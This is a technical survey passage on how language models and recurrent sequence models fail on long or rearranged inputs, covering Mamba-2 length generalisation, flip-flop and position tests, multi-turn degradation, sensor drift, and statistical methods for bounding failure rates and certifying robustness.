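A recurrent layer needs no position codes and can run for any number of steps, but it may also fail on sequences longer than those it was trained on. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stuffed Mamba*, hid a five-digit passkey among repeated filler sentences and asked Mamba-2 for it at the end. All but the smallest of the models they tested were nearly perfect up to 8,000 tokens and poor or useless beyond 16,000. They failed even when the passkey was among the most recent tokens, so the gradual loss of older information does not explain the failure.

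Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to too little forgetting. Reading one item from the state also picks up a little of every other stored item that overlaps with it. For example, two random directions in 128 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.09, so if a layer keeps 1,000 items at full strength, their combined interference is about 2.8 times as large as the item being read. If old items instead shrink by 1% per token, the interference stays near 0.6 for texts of any length.

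Some heads in Mamba-2 still held more than 99.7% of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues multiplied the retention factors by 0.9999 and also weakened new inputs. The smaller retention factors leave at most 44% of a token's contribution after 8,192 steps and 4% after 32,768. Without retraining, these changes improved predictions on long texts but worsened them on short ones. A contracting model would forget at a guaranteed rate, but Mamba-2 has to learn when to forget, and short training texts rarely require forgetting.

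In experiments with Mamba-2, the training length needed for the model to learn to forget grew linearly with state size, and was about 62,000 tokens for the model with 370 million parameters. The linear fit cannot hold at every size, since it gives a negative length for the smallest model tested. The longest text in which a model could find a passkey hidden among repeated filler grew exponentially with state size and reached 256,000 tokens. But repeated filler adds almost no information, so this result does not show how much varied text the state can hold.

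Buitrago Ruiz and Gu offer a different explanation, the unexplored states hypothesis. During training, every text starts from a state of zeros and ends after a fixed number of tokens, so the model never learns to work from the states that longer texts produce. In a small Mamba-2 model, the spread of the state values almost doubled between token 2,048 and token 8,192.

To test the hypothesis, they continued training finished Mamba-2 models for 100 steps from various non-zero starting states, using about 0.02% of the original training budget.

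| Starting state | 370 million parameters | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise of fixed size | slight improvement | no improvement | no improvement |
| Noise with the mean and variance of real final states | large improvement | large improvement | still fails |
| Final state of a different text | generalises to 32k | generalises to 32k | generalises to 32k |
| Final state of the preceding part of the same text | generalises to 32k | generalises to 32k | generalises to 32k |

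The more realistic the starting states, the better the models generalised. Starting from the state left by an unrelated text worked about as well as continuing the same text, so the models did not need training on long texts. After 500 training steps, they generalised from sequences of 2,000 tokens to sequences of 128,000.

One of Chen and colleagues' own observations fits this hypothesis better than it fits the overload explanation. When they ran Mamba-2 on a text of only line breaks, which contains almost no information, the state values of some heads still grew sharply beyond the training length.

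The two studies differ on how long the training texts must be. Chen and colleagues also carried states over between training texts, but their 370-million-parameter model needed far longer texts than the 2,000 tokens that sufficed for Buitrago Ruiz and Gu. The difference may come from the tests, since Chen and colleagues required stable predictions for a million tokens. The studies also give different training lengths for the official Mamba-2 models, 8,000 tokens in one and 2,048 in the other. If the smaller number is right, the models could find the passkey at up to four times their training length.

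Both studies found that more training on short texts can make generalisation to longer ones worse. A Mamba-2 model with 85 million parameters began to fail only after training on 7.5 times the amount of text usually recommended for its size. Testers therefore have to test the final model, because an earlier checkpoint may pass tests that the final one fails.

### Flip-flop: remembering one bit

Natural texts mix all these causes, so researchers use synthetic tasks to separate them. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, reduce memory to a single bit. Each item is a list of instructions, *w* for write, *r* for read and *i* for ignore, with a bit after each one. The bit after a read must repeat the bit after the latest write. A complete item looks like this:

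`w 1 i 0 r 1 w 0 i 1 i 1 i 1 r`

The correct next symbol is 0. This item also exposes several shortcuts, because a model that copied the first written bit, the last bit read, the most recent bit or the most common bit would answer 1.

The training and test sequences all had 512 symbols. "Ignore" made up 80% of the freely drawn instructions in training, 98% in a sparse test set and 10% in a dense one. A write came every 10 instructions on average in training and every 100 in the sparse set, so the relevant bit was typically farther back in the sparse set.

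The main transformer, with six layers and 19 million parameters, made no errors on items like those in training. It made occasional errors on both the sparse and dense sets, at a rate that varied between training runs and even between checkpoints of the same run. An LSTM with only 133,000 parameters made no errors on either set in any of 100 runs, although the sparse set alone contains 353,875 reads.

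Liu, Ash and colleagues evaluated 10,625 transformers. Penalising spread-out attention cut the error rate about tenfold but did not eliminate errors, partly because the sharpened attention sometimes focused on the wrong write instruction. Including sparse and dense sequences in training worked best, and 6 of 25 runs then had no detected errors. A two-layer transformer can in principle solve the task exactly, so the errors come from the solutions that training finds rather than from a limit of the architecture.

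They also trained a one-layer transformer on items of 500 symbols and tested it on an item of 834. Attention stayed on the latest write at first but later drifted to recent symbols that carried no information. They suspect the position codes caused the drift.

### State tracking and copying

In a flip-flop item, each write makes everything before it irrelevant. State tracking is harder because the final state depends on every step. For example, if three cups stand in the order A, B, C, swapping the first two and then the last two gives B, C, A, and a model that misses either swap gets the wrong order.

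*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) compares two transformers on tracking how items are arranged after a series of swaps. The ordinary transformer has seven different layers, while the recurrent one applies a single layer repeatedly, once per swap. The recurrent model is recurrent in depth and does not carry a state from token to token. On 11 to 19 swaps, more than in training, it got the whole arrangement right in 90.6% of cases, compared with 28.1% for the ordinary transformer. On 20 to 40 swaps, the figures were 4.6% and 0%, and on 40 to 80 swaps the recurrent model no longer had an advantage. Scoring each item separately would have made the failure look milder, because the recurrent model still put 36.1% of items in the right place on 20 to 40 swaps.

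*The UNDO Flip-Flop* (2026) adds an instruction to the flip-flop task that restores an earlier value, so the model must keep old bits as well as the latest one. State space models can represent the ordinary task exactly at finite precision, but they do not necessarily learn it or the harder variant.

Copying a random string tests whether a model's recurrent state retains the whole string. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained a Mamba-2 model with 45 million parameters on strings of 50 to 100 characters and tested it on strings of 300. It copied 27% of the characters correctly, or 47% when training had passed states between texts. Lack of capacity is unlikely to explain the remaining errors, since a similar model in Chen and colleagues' study has 1.6 million state values, far more than 300 characters require.

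### Hybrids and the older findings

Hybrids could combine the LSTM's strength in state tracking with the transformer's strength in recall, but ordinary training does not always achieve this. *Delayed Attention Training Improves Length Generalization in Transformer–RNN Hybrids* (2025) found that simple hybrids failed on longer sequences when a task required both state tracking and recall, because their attention layers learned shortcuts. Delaying attention training solved the problem. In *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026), however, small hybrids trained on sequences of 20 to 50 steps did better on longer ones than a pure transformer or a pure Mamba model. How well hybrids handle longer sequences seems to depend on the task and the training method as well as the architecture.

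In language modelling, the recurrent layers of a hybrid can still cause failures. *Neural Attention Search Linear* (2026) reports that a Gated DeltaNet hybrid predicted text slightly better than its rivals within the training length but failed beyond it. The second correction in Liu, He and Qiu's table addresses this weakness. Their software splits the text into overlapping chunks of 4,096 tokens and restarts the recurrent layers for each one, so the layers' state never covers a longer text.

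A perfect passkey score is weak evidence of length generalisation, because models can pass the passkey task and still fail harder retrieval tasks. At 64k, an uncorrected DeltaNet hybrid with 776 million parameters found a number hidden in repeated filler 99% of the time, but 0% of the time when the filler consisted of essays. With both corrections, it scored 100% and 90% on these tasks, and 53% when the hidden item was a long random identifier.

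Sliding-window hybrids did best beyond the training length, but the hybrids with recurrent layers overtook them after further training on texts of 32,000 tokens. An architecture that generalises poorly from short texts may therefore still be the better choice for a developer who has the resources to train on long ones.

*Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) suggests that a full state is not the only reason recurrent models fail at recall. Two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were given the phone number to look for before they were given the phone book. They had to store only one entry, but their accuracy still fell as the phone book grew. Marking the right entry with the word "target" more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books. The layers that write to the state apparently act before the network has identified the relevant entry.

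The proof that softmax attention dilutes as sequences grow still applies to current transformers that use it unmodified. Mamba-2's failure beyond its training length can be repaired, and it partly recurs in hybrid models. The flip-flop errors are well established only for fairly small transformers trained on the flip-flop task. When the task was rewritten as sentences about a light switch, language models with up to 20 billion parameters did worse as the text got longer, but these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the result is little evidence about current ones.

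None of these experiments tests a leading 2026 model on sequences longer than those it was trained on. Testing a model with a million-token context at twice that length requires two million tokens per test item. Benchmarks within the advertised context window take much less compute, but they don't measure how a model performs past its training length.

### A length test

The tester first finds the training length $L$, then tests the model at lengths such as $L/4$, $L/2$, $L$, $2L$, $4L$ and $8L$. These lengths are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, which makes it easy to see whether performance falls suddenly just after $L$ or declines gradually.

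The difficulty of the task has to stay constant as sequences get longer. A model that gets each swap right 99% of the time succeeds on 90% of items with 10 swaps but only 45% of items with 80, even if length itself does no harm. Testers should therefore keep the number of writes, swaps or facts fixed and add only irrelevant text. One series of items should keep the fact at a fixed distance from the question and add text before the fact, to test whether old text interferes with recall of a recent fact. Another should place the fact at the beginning, so that its distance from the question grows too. Each series needs both repeated and varied filler.

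Accuracy rounded to whole per cents hides the first signs of failure. The following results are illustrative, with 30,000 independent items at each length:

| Length | Errors | Error rate | 95% interval | Rounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L$ | 0 | 0% | 0–0.01% | 100% |
| $2L$ | 3 | 0.01% | 0.002–0.03% | 100% |
| $4L$ | 60 | 0.2% | 0.15–0.26% | 100% |
| $8L$ | 2,400 | 8% | 7.7–8.3% | 92% |

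The error rate rises twentyfold between $2L$ and $4L$, but the rounded accuracy does not change. Also plotting the error rate on a logarithmic axis makes the rise visible. Small error rates matter when a task involves many memory operations. At an error rate of 0.1% per read, a program that makes 1,000 independent reads has a 63% chance of at least one error.

If a test finds no errors in $n$ independent items, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. A hundred items without an error are consistent with a rate of 3%, and showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 error-free items. Several reads in one sequence are not independent, because one damaged state can cause errors in all of them, so the tester should count sequences with at least one error.

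When the model fails, a few changes to the same items help identify the cause:

| Change | Likely cause if accuracy recovers |
|---|---|
| Limit layers with position codes to distances seen in training | Unseen positions |
| Scale attention scores with the logarithm of length | Dilution |
| Restart the recurrent layers at most $L$ tokens before the question, keeping the fact | Overloaded or unexplored states |
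| Replace varied filler with repeated filler | Too much information for the state |
| Put the question before the text | The model had to store too much before it knew what mattered |

For recurrent models, a tester can also compare the next-token probabilities with and without the oldest part of the text. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found that removing distant tokens changed the predictions of failing models far more than it should have. The effect was smaller after training with passed states.

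## Position, distractors and conversation history

Language models can also fail on texts well within their context window, the maximum length the developer says they support. In several current models, this is a million tokens. A tester can rearrange the facts and the question within a text that fits the window, without changing the correct answer.

### Moving the relevant passage

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models questions from Google searches along with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Only one passage contained the answer. The others were the most relevant passages a search program could find that did not contain it. The researchers reordered the passages to vary the answer's position in the context.

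GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of the questions correctly with no passages and 88.3% with only the passage containing the answer. With 20 or 30 passages, accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, highest when that passage came first or last. In the worst positions, accuracy dropped by more than 20 percentage points, to below the 56.1% the model scored with no passages.

"Lost in the Middle" tested lookup alone by replacing the Wikipedia passages with up to 300 pairs of random identifiers and asking for the partner of one identifier. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect, while several other models did worst when the pair was in the middle of the input, as they had with the passages. Putting the question both before and after the text made lookup nearly perfect, because a left-to-right model could then search for the identifier as it read. The same change made little difference with the Wikipedia passages,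 so lookup was probably not the only difficulty in that task.

Those models are long out of date, and later work did not always find a U-shaped pattern. *HELMET* (2024) placed facts at six depths in texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best when the fact was near the end, but in long inputs they often found a fact in the middle more reliably than one at the start.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, moved the question instead of the evidence. They placed a school mathematics problem either at the end of the context or in the middle, surrounded by other problems with or without solutions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for one older model, MiMo-v2-Flash, and four newer ones:

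| Model | 64K tokens of solved problems, end | The same, middle | 8K tokens of unsolved problems, end | The same, middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96 | 8 | 98 | 22 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 | 68 | 100 | 44 |
| GLM-5.1 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 96 | 100 | 68 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94 | 96 | 98 | 78 |

Each percentage comes from only 50 problems, so differences of a few points mean little. Three of the four newer models coped when the surrounding problems were solved, but all four did much worse when they were unsolved. The surrounding text mattered as much as the position. With 64K tokens of encyclopedia and news text, MiMo-v2-Flash did slightly better when the test problem was in the middle than when it was at the end.

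When the target problem was in the middle of the prompt, 76% of the five older models' wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% when it was at the end, so the models had apparently solved the wrong problem. Adding a second copy of the target problem at the end brought all nine models to within four points of their normal accuracy at 8K. Zhang, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that interference from similar questions may describe the result better than position does. A prompt full of unsolved problems gives a model little indication of which one to answer, so much of the drop may be due to the format rather than a failure of reasoning.

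*Lost in the Noise* (2026) describes another format effect, in which the model tends to answer only the last message if a random chat history follows the question.

### Adding text while the task stays the same

*Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy et al., 2024) tested models on true-or-false questions that required combining two facts, with padding added around them. Average accuracy fell from 92% to 68% by 3,000 tokens, a length far below the models' stated limits. RULER (2024) made the usual search for one hidden sentence harder by adding several hidden items, chains of variables and word counts. Of 17 models with a stated limit of at least 32,000 tokens, only about half performed satisfactorily at that length.

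A model may fail these tests because it does not find the facts or because it cannot use them. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out the first cause in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put all the evidence at the start, then filler, then the question, and checked separately whether the model could recite the evidence and question word for word. With multiple-choice problems extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited both for 970 out of 1,000 problems, but its accuracy on the problems still fell by 24.2%.

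Replacing the filler with spaces did not remove the effect. In one example, the prompt included $x_1 = 100$ and $x_2 = x_1$. After 25,000 spaces, the model correctly wrote that $x_2$ equals 100, then wrote that $x_2$ was unknown and that it could not calculate $x_3$.

Two further experiments were meant to isolate the effect of length. In the first, masking kept the model from attending to the filler. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list fell from 97% to 47%. In the second, the spaces came before the evidence, which was right next to the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20%.

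Neither experiment fully supports the claim that length alone is harmful. Masking leaves the evidence far from the question, and the models' rotary position codes depend on distance. Moving the spaces to the front removes that distance, but the model still attends to thousands of spaces. If masked tokens came first, nearly all the relevant distances would be the same as in the short prompt, so the model should give almost the same answer. The experiments show that long inputs can hurt performance even when the evidence is easy to find, but the cause may be distance in the masking experiment and diluted attention in the other.

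Larger commercial models of the time generally lost less. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and Gemini 2.0 gained 6. But Claude's accuracy on four-option questions reportedly fell from 82% to 15%. Guessing would give 25%, so refusals or answers the scoring software could not read probably explain part of this drop. The published table also contains identical results for Claude on two tasks, which suggests a copying error.

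Current models do not show one consistent effect of length. Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, shortened the same prompts in two ways. One cut out the middle, while the other kept every relevant fact and removed only filler. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on BABILong, a test that scatters simple facts through passages from books:

| Model | Full text, before removing filler | A quarter of the text, all facts kept | A quarter of the text, middle cut out |
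|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6 | 27.9 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5 | 42.9 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.5 | 73.3 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3 | 95.0 | 30.8 |

Cutting out the middle left the facts intact in fewer than 1% of the samples, so the last column shows the effect of losing facts, not of shortening the text. Removing only filler helped the two weaker models and made no significant difference to the two stronger ones. The texts had at most 32,000 tokens, and a quarter of them had no filler to remove. Scoring required an exact match with the first line of the answer, so some low scores may reflect formatting.

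*GraphNIAH* (2026) tests reasoning over graphs hidden in much longer texts. GPT-5.6-Luna scored 38–44% at every length from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. Gemini-3.8-Flash fell from 71% to 60%, but the change was not statistically significant. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tests models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on synthetic tasks of 128,000 tokens. Leading models did well on several basic versions, but performance dropped sharply as the tasks became harder.

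Results also seem to conflict on whether the kind of distractor matters. *GraphNIAH* found no clear difference between types such as essays, code and encyclopedia text. In *UNREAL* (2026), passages retrieved for their relevance to the question lowered scores more than random passages did, and the gap grew as more passages were added. The two experiments vary different things, since changing the filler's topic need not make it resemble the answer. A test with only random filler can therefore make a model look more robust than it will be in a search application, where most wrong passages resemble the right one.

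### Removing shared words

A model can find the answer by matching words when the question repeats words from the hidden sentence. NoLiMa (2025) avoids this repetition. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the hidden sentence places Yuki's home next to the Semper Opera House, and the task is to name the character who has been to Dresden. Answering requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden. In the original NoLiMa results, GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens.

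*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) compares NoLiMa with an ordinary question-answering task for two small models:

| Model and test | 4K tokens | 32K tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary questions | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary questions | 85.2% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 4.0% |

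Adjusting the position codes based on the question increased Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score at 4K tokens to 56.5%, so part of the failure could be corrected without retraining. Results from these small models are weak evidence about the leading ones, and developers rarely publish such scores. Zhang, Huang and colleagues found that the main results tables for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 included none of seven well-known families of long-context tests.

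Some developers do report results on MRCR v2. In its eight-needle version, a long conversation contains eight identical requests, for example for a poem on one subject, and the model has to reproduce a particular one of the eight replies. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, reports that the new model scores 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens and 96.3% between 512,000 and a million, compared with 91.5% and 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

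Newer models do not always score higher on long contexts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* reports 76% for Opus 4.6 at a million tokens, compared with 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The later Opus 4.7 scored only 32.2% at that length, according to All Things How, a technology site that cites Anthropic's system card.

A high MRCR score shows that a model can tell similar passages apart and copy the right one, but not that it can find a sentence that shares no words with the question, as in NoLiMa. The official score measures how similar the copied text is to the right reply, so a score of 96.3% does not mean that 96.3% of the replies were correct.

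### Splitting one instruction over several turns

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces. A small language model simulated the user and chose which piece to reveal next. In one example, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

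The experiment covered 15 models, 600 instructions and six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and mathematics. Revealing an instruction one piece per turn lowered average performance by 39% compared with giving the complete instruction at once. Models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they received all the pieces as a list in one message, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The simulation also scored conversations leniently, counting each one as a success as soon as any attempt was correct.

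Two additional versions help explain the loss. These are average scores on four of the tasks:

| How the user gives the instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All pieces listed in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, then all pieces again at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| Every turn repeats all earlier pieces | 65.3 | 61.8 |

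For GPT-4o, restating everything at the end recovered 17.5 of the 31.8 points lost between the list and the gradual conversation. Having to gather scattered facts cannot explain the other 14.3 points, because the last message contained all the information. The model's own earlier replies are a likely cause, since Laban and Hayashi found that models often answered too early, made assumptions about missing details, and then held on to their mistakes.

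Most of the decline came from less consistent results between runs. Laban and Hayashi ran every conversation ten times and compared the 90th percentile of the scores with the 10th. The 90th percentile, which they used to measure best performance, fell by 16%, while the gap between the two percentiles more than doubled to about 50 points. Running each conversation only once would not reveal this gap. With random sampling turned off, GPT-4o's gap shrank to about 3 points for complete instructions but stayed around 30 for instructions given gradually.

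Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models have the necessary ability but misjudge what the user wants. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, provide some support for this. They trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to respond to information spread over several messages as they do when it arrives in one. The models reached 92–100% of their single-message performance, so splitting the instruction does not inevitably cause the drop.

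The 39% figure is for models from 2025 or earlier. Chen, Wu and Leskovec write that leading models still have the problem. OpenAI claims that earlier models sometimes mistook a correction for a new task and that GPT-6 Astra handles corrections better, but its announcement gives no benchmark score for this.

### Separating the causes of a failure

To separate the causes, a tester can run each question with only the relevant evidence and again with the full context. Suppose a model answers 94 of 100 questions correctly from the evidence alone but misses 24 of those 94 in the full context. The tester then asks it to quote the evidence for the 24 it missed. The 9 questions for which it cannot are retrieval failures. In 6 others, it may have answered a different question, refused, or used a format that the scoring software rejected. The remaining 9, where the model had the right evidence but drew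 a wrong conclusion, are reasoning failures.

The count of retrieval failures may be too low, because a model can find a sentence when told to quote it but overlook it while answering. This problem also affects the results of Du, Tian and colleagues, who tested recitation and problem solving in separate runs. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) avoids it by using a version of NoLiMa that requires the model to give the answer and its supporting sentence together. The paper identifies retrieval as the main difficulty, while Du, Tian and colleagues emphasise what happens after retrieval. The designs partly explain the disagreement, since NoLiMa makes the evidence hard to find and Du, Tian and colleagues made it as easy to find as possible.

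Having a model quote the relevant text from a long prompt, then giving it that quotation in a new, short prompt, can both test whether prompt length is hurting performance and reduce the harm. With 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on mathematics problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most about 4 points on RULER's question-answering tasks.

### Drift in time series and sensor data

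In sensor data, old readings can also become misleading when conditions change. Suppose an office building uses less electricity on warm days because it needs less heating. After the owner installs air conditioning, it uses more on warm days. The relation between temperature and consumption has drifted, so a forecaster that learned the old relation will make errors even if every reading is correct.

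The model's memory can also be out of date. Take a state that tracks the recent average of a sensor:

$$m_t = a\,m_{t-1} + (1-a)\,x_t$$

If the readings jump from 20 to 30, the state is still off by $10a^k$ after $k$ new readings. With $a = 0.95$ it takes 45 readings to come within 1 of the new level, and with $a = 0.8$ it takes 11. By contrast, an attention model with a window of 168 hourly readings can attend to readings from before the change for up to a week, after which they are no longer in the window.

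To find out which part is out of date, the tester restarts the model after the change and gives it only new readings. If the forecasts improve, the old state or context was causing errors. If they remain poor once the model has enough new readings, the weights probably encode the old relation, and the model needs retraining.

Randomly dividing the data into training and test sets hides drift, because a reading from 10 o'clock may end up in training and the one from 11 o'clock in the test. A time-ordered split trains on January to June, for example, tunes the settings on July and tests on August. The tester then moves all three periods forward by a month and repeats the test. Three details matter:

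- The tester calculates averages and scaling factors from the training period only.
- If the model forecasts 12 hours ahead, the last training target must come before the first test target. Earlier readings may still serve as test inputs, since they would be available in use.
- A general forecaster may have seen public data during training, so its test data should be newer than its training data.

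An average error can still hide a serious failure. If the error is normally 1 but rises to 10 for 50 out of 10,000 steps, the average is only 1.045. Recovery time measures how long such a failure lasts. For a change at step $c$ and an error of $e_t$ at step $t$, one definition is

$$R = \min\left\{k \ge 0 : \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=0}^{w-1} e_{c+k+i} \le (1+\rho)\,e^*\right\}$$

Here $e^*$ is the normal error under the new conditions, $\rho$ is the permitted excess, such as 10%, and $w$ is the number of steps over which the average error must stay low. A model trained on data from after the change gives a better estimate of $e^*$ than the old error level does, because the new conditions can be harder to predict.

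The tester should measure recovery after many changes, including artificial ones at known times. If the recording ends 500 steps after a change and the model has not recovered, the tester should report the recovery time as "more than 500 steps". Leaving such cases out would make recovery look faster than it is.

A model that adapts quickly to a real change may also react too strongly to a faulty reading. In the example above, a single faulty reading that is 10 too high moves the state by 0.5 with $a = 0.95$ but by 2 with $a = 0.8$. The tester therefore needs recordings with brief faults as well as lasting changes.

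## Statistical testing and reproducibility

No verifier can handle a complete large language model, so claims about its reliability come from running it on sample inputs. Such a claim applies only to the distribution from which the tester drew the samples, and it holds with limited confidence, usually 95%.

### Failure rates from a sample

Suppose a tester runs $n$ independent trials and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

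$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a length test produces no failures in $n$ independent trials, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. The bound rises to about $4.7/n$ with one failure and $7.8/n$ with three. Three failures in 3,000 trials therefore give a measured rate of 0.1% and an upper bound of about 0.26%.

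The bound on the failure rate does not hold if the developer uses the same test to choose a model. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. If a developer tests 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%, though it is no better than the others. The developer therefore needs to test the version that passed on a fresh sample. The same is true after a repair, because the repair may work only on the prompts that exposed the fault.

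### Steps of one sequence are not separate trials

A damaged hidden state or a misleading early answer can cause many errors in a row. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between errors at any two steps of the same sequence. For estimating an error rate, $N$ sequences of $m$ steps are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent observations. With 100 sequences of 50 steps and $\rho = 0.2$, this is $5{,}000 / 10.8$, or about 463. If the measured error rate is 5%, the 95% interval is about ±2.0 percentage points. Treating all 5,000 steps as independent would give ±0.6.

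Adding sequences raises the effective number much more than lengthening them. Doubling the number of sequences raises it to 926, while doubling their length raises it only to 481. With 100 sequences, the effective number cannot exceed $N/\rho = 500$, however long the sequences are.

For a device that runs continuously, the correlation between steps usually fades as they get further apart. If the correlation is $r$ between neighbouring steps and shrinks by another factor of $r$ with each further step, a long recording of $n$ steps is equivalent to about $n(1-r)/(1+r)$ independent observations. With $r = 0.9$, 5,000 steps are equivalent to about 263. A longer recording does help in this case, because its distant parts are nearly independent.

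The tester can estimate the correlation from the errors, or compute the interval without that estimate by repeatedly resampling whole sequences. Neither method works if the test finds no errors. The tester then has to count whole sequences, as in the length tests, because 100 error-free sequences do not show that the error rate per step is below $3/5{,}000$, or 0.06%.

### Average-case and worst-case claims

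A failure rate measured on random inputs is an average, but an attacker can choose the inputs that cause failures. Suppose one token in a vocabulary of 100,000 makes a model fail wherever it appears. A tester who inserts a random token in each of 30,000 trials has a 74% chance of never drawing it. If no trial fails, the resulting upper bound of 0.01% on the failure rate is correct for random insertions, but an attacker who knows the token succeeds every time.

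Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, measure the average case with a method called RoMA. They estimate the probability that a random input $x$ from the perturbation set receives the same label as the original $x_0$:

$$\Pr_{x \,:\, \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\big[\arg\max_j f(x)_j = \arg\max_j f(x_0)_j\big]$$

The program runs the model on up to 1,000 changed inputs and records the confidence of the runner-up class. It tests whether these values follow a normal distribution and transforms them if they do not. The fitted curve then gives the probability that the runner-up overtakes the original label.

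Suppose the runner-up's confidence averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.075, and the label changes at 0.5. The threshold is four standard deviations above the mean, so under a normal distribution the probability of a change is about 3 in 100,000. Counting alone, with no failures in 1,000 trials, could show only that the rate is below 0.3%. The more precise estimate holds only if the normal curve remains accurate far beyond the observed values.

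Levy and colleagues compared RoMA with an exact algorithm on six small networks, and the results differed by at most one percentage point. But these networks failed on 11% to 95% of the inputs, so the comparison is weak evidence of RoMA's accuracy when failures are rare. The exact algorithm was faster on two of the six. On five aircraft collision-avoidance networks, RoMA finished within 16 minutes, but the exact algorithm did not finish in 24 hours, so RoMA's estimates could not be checked against exact results.

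The language models in the study are two versions of BERT with 110 million parameters, trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. The program replaced words with others that had similar embeddings, and the models kept the correct label in 97.2% and 96.6% of cases. The confidence values failed the normality test for 18% of the sentences with one model and 25% with the other. Some label changes may have been justified, since words with opposite meanings can have similar embeddings.

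For typing errors, the values were not normally distributed even after the transformation. An estimate from 500 sentences still came within 0.2 percentage points of the result of testing every possible single-letter replacement in all 1,821 sentences. This supports simple counting more than the normal model, because averaging over a random sample does not require normally distributed values.

Levy and colleagues measured robustness before deployment, but a program could in principle measure it for each input during use. The word-replacement test took under 36 minutes for the whole dataset, or about 1.2 seconds per sentence. For a large language model, up to 1,000 additional runs per request would usually take too much computation.

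### Certificates over a distribution of prompts

Counting correct answers can also produce a certificate of a model's accuracy on a family of prompts. For example, a program might generate questions about a customer's order by drawing a name, an order for the facts, a wording and up to five irrelevant sentences. If the model answers 225 of 250 generated questions correctly, an exact binomial calculation puts its accuracy on this distribution between about 86% and 93%, with 95% confidence. The calculation works for any model architecture and does not require access to the weights.

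The certificate depends on how the program draws the prompts. Suppose the model answers 96% correctly with fewer than five irrelevant sentences and 70% with five. If one in six generated prompts has five, the overall accuracy is 92%. If half of the real prompts have five, the accuracy in use is 83%. Reporting accuracy separately for each group lets a reader recalculate the overall figure for a different mixture, but each group then needs its own sample.

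### Randomised smoothing by deletion

Randomised smoothing obtains a worst-case guarantee from samples by putting a random step in front of the model. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, developed a version for sequences:

1. The program makes many copies of the input and deletes each element of each copy with probability $p_{\text{del}}$.
2. It runs the original classifier on every shortened copy and returns the majority label.
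3. It repeats this with fresh copies to find a lower confidence bound $\mu$ on the share that receives this label.
4. It calculates from $\mu$ and $p_{\text{del}}$ how many edits cannot change the majority.

The last step is easiest to follow for $r$ substitutions. With probability $p_{\text{del}}^r$, the program happens to delete all the substituted elements, and what remains could equally have come from the original input. The attacker can influence only the other copies, whose share is $1 - p_{\text{del}}^r$. The majority is therefore safe as long as

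$$\mu - (1 - p_{\text{del}}^r) > \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad r^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5 - \mu)}{\ln p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

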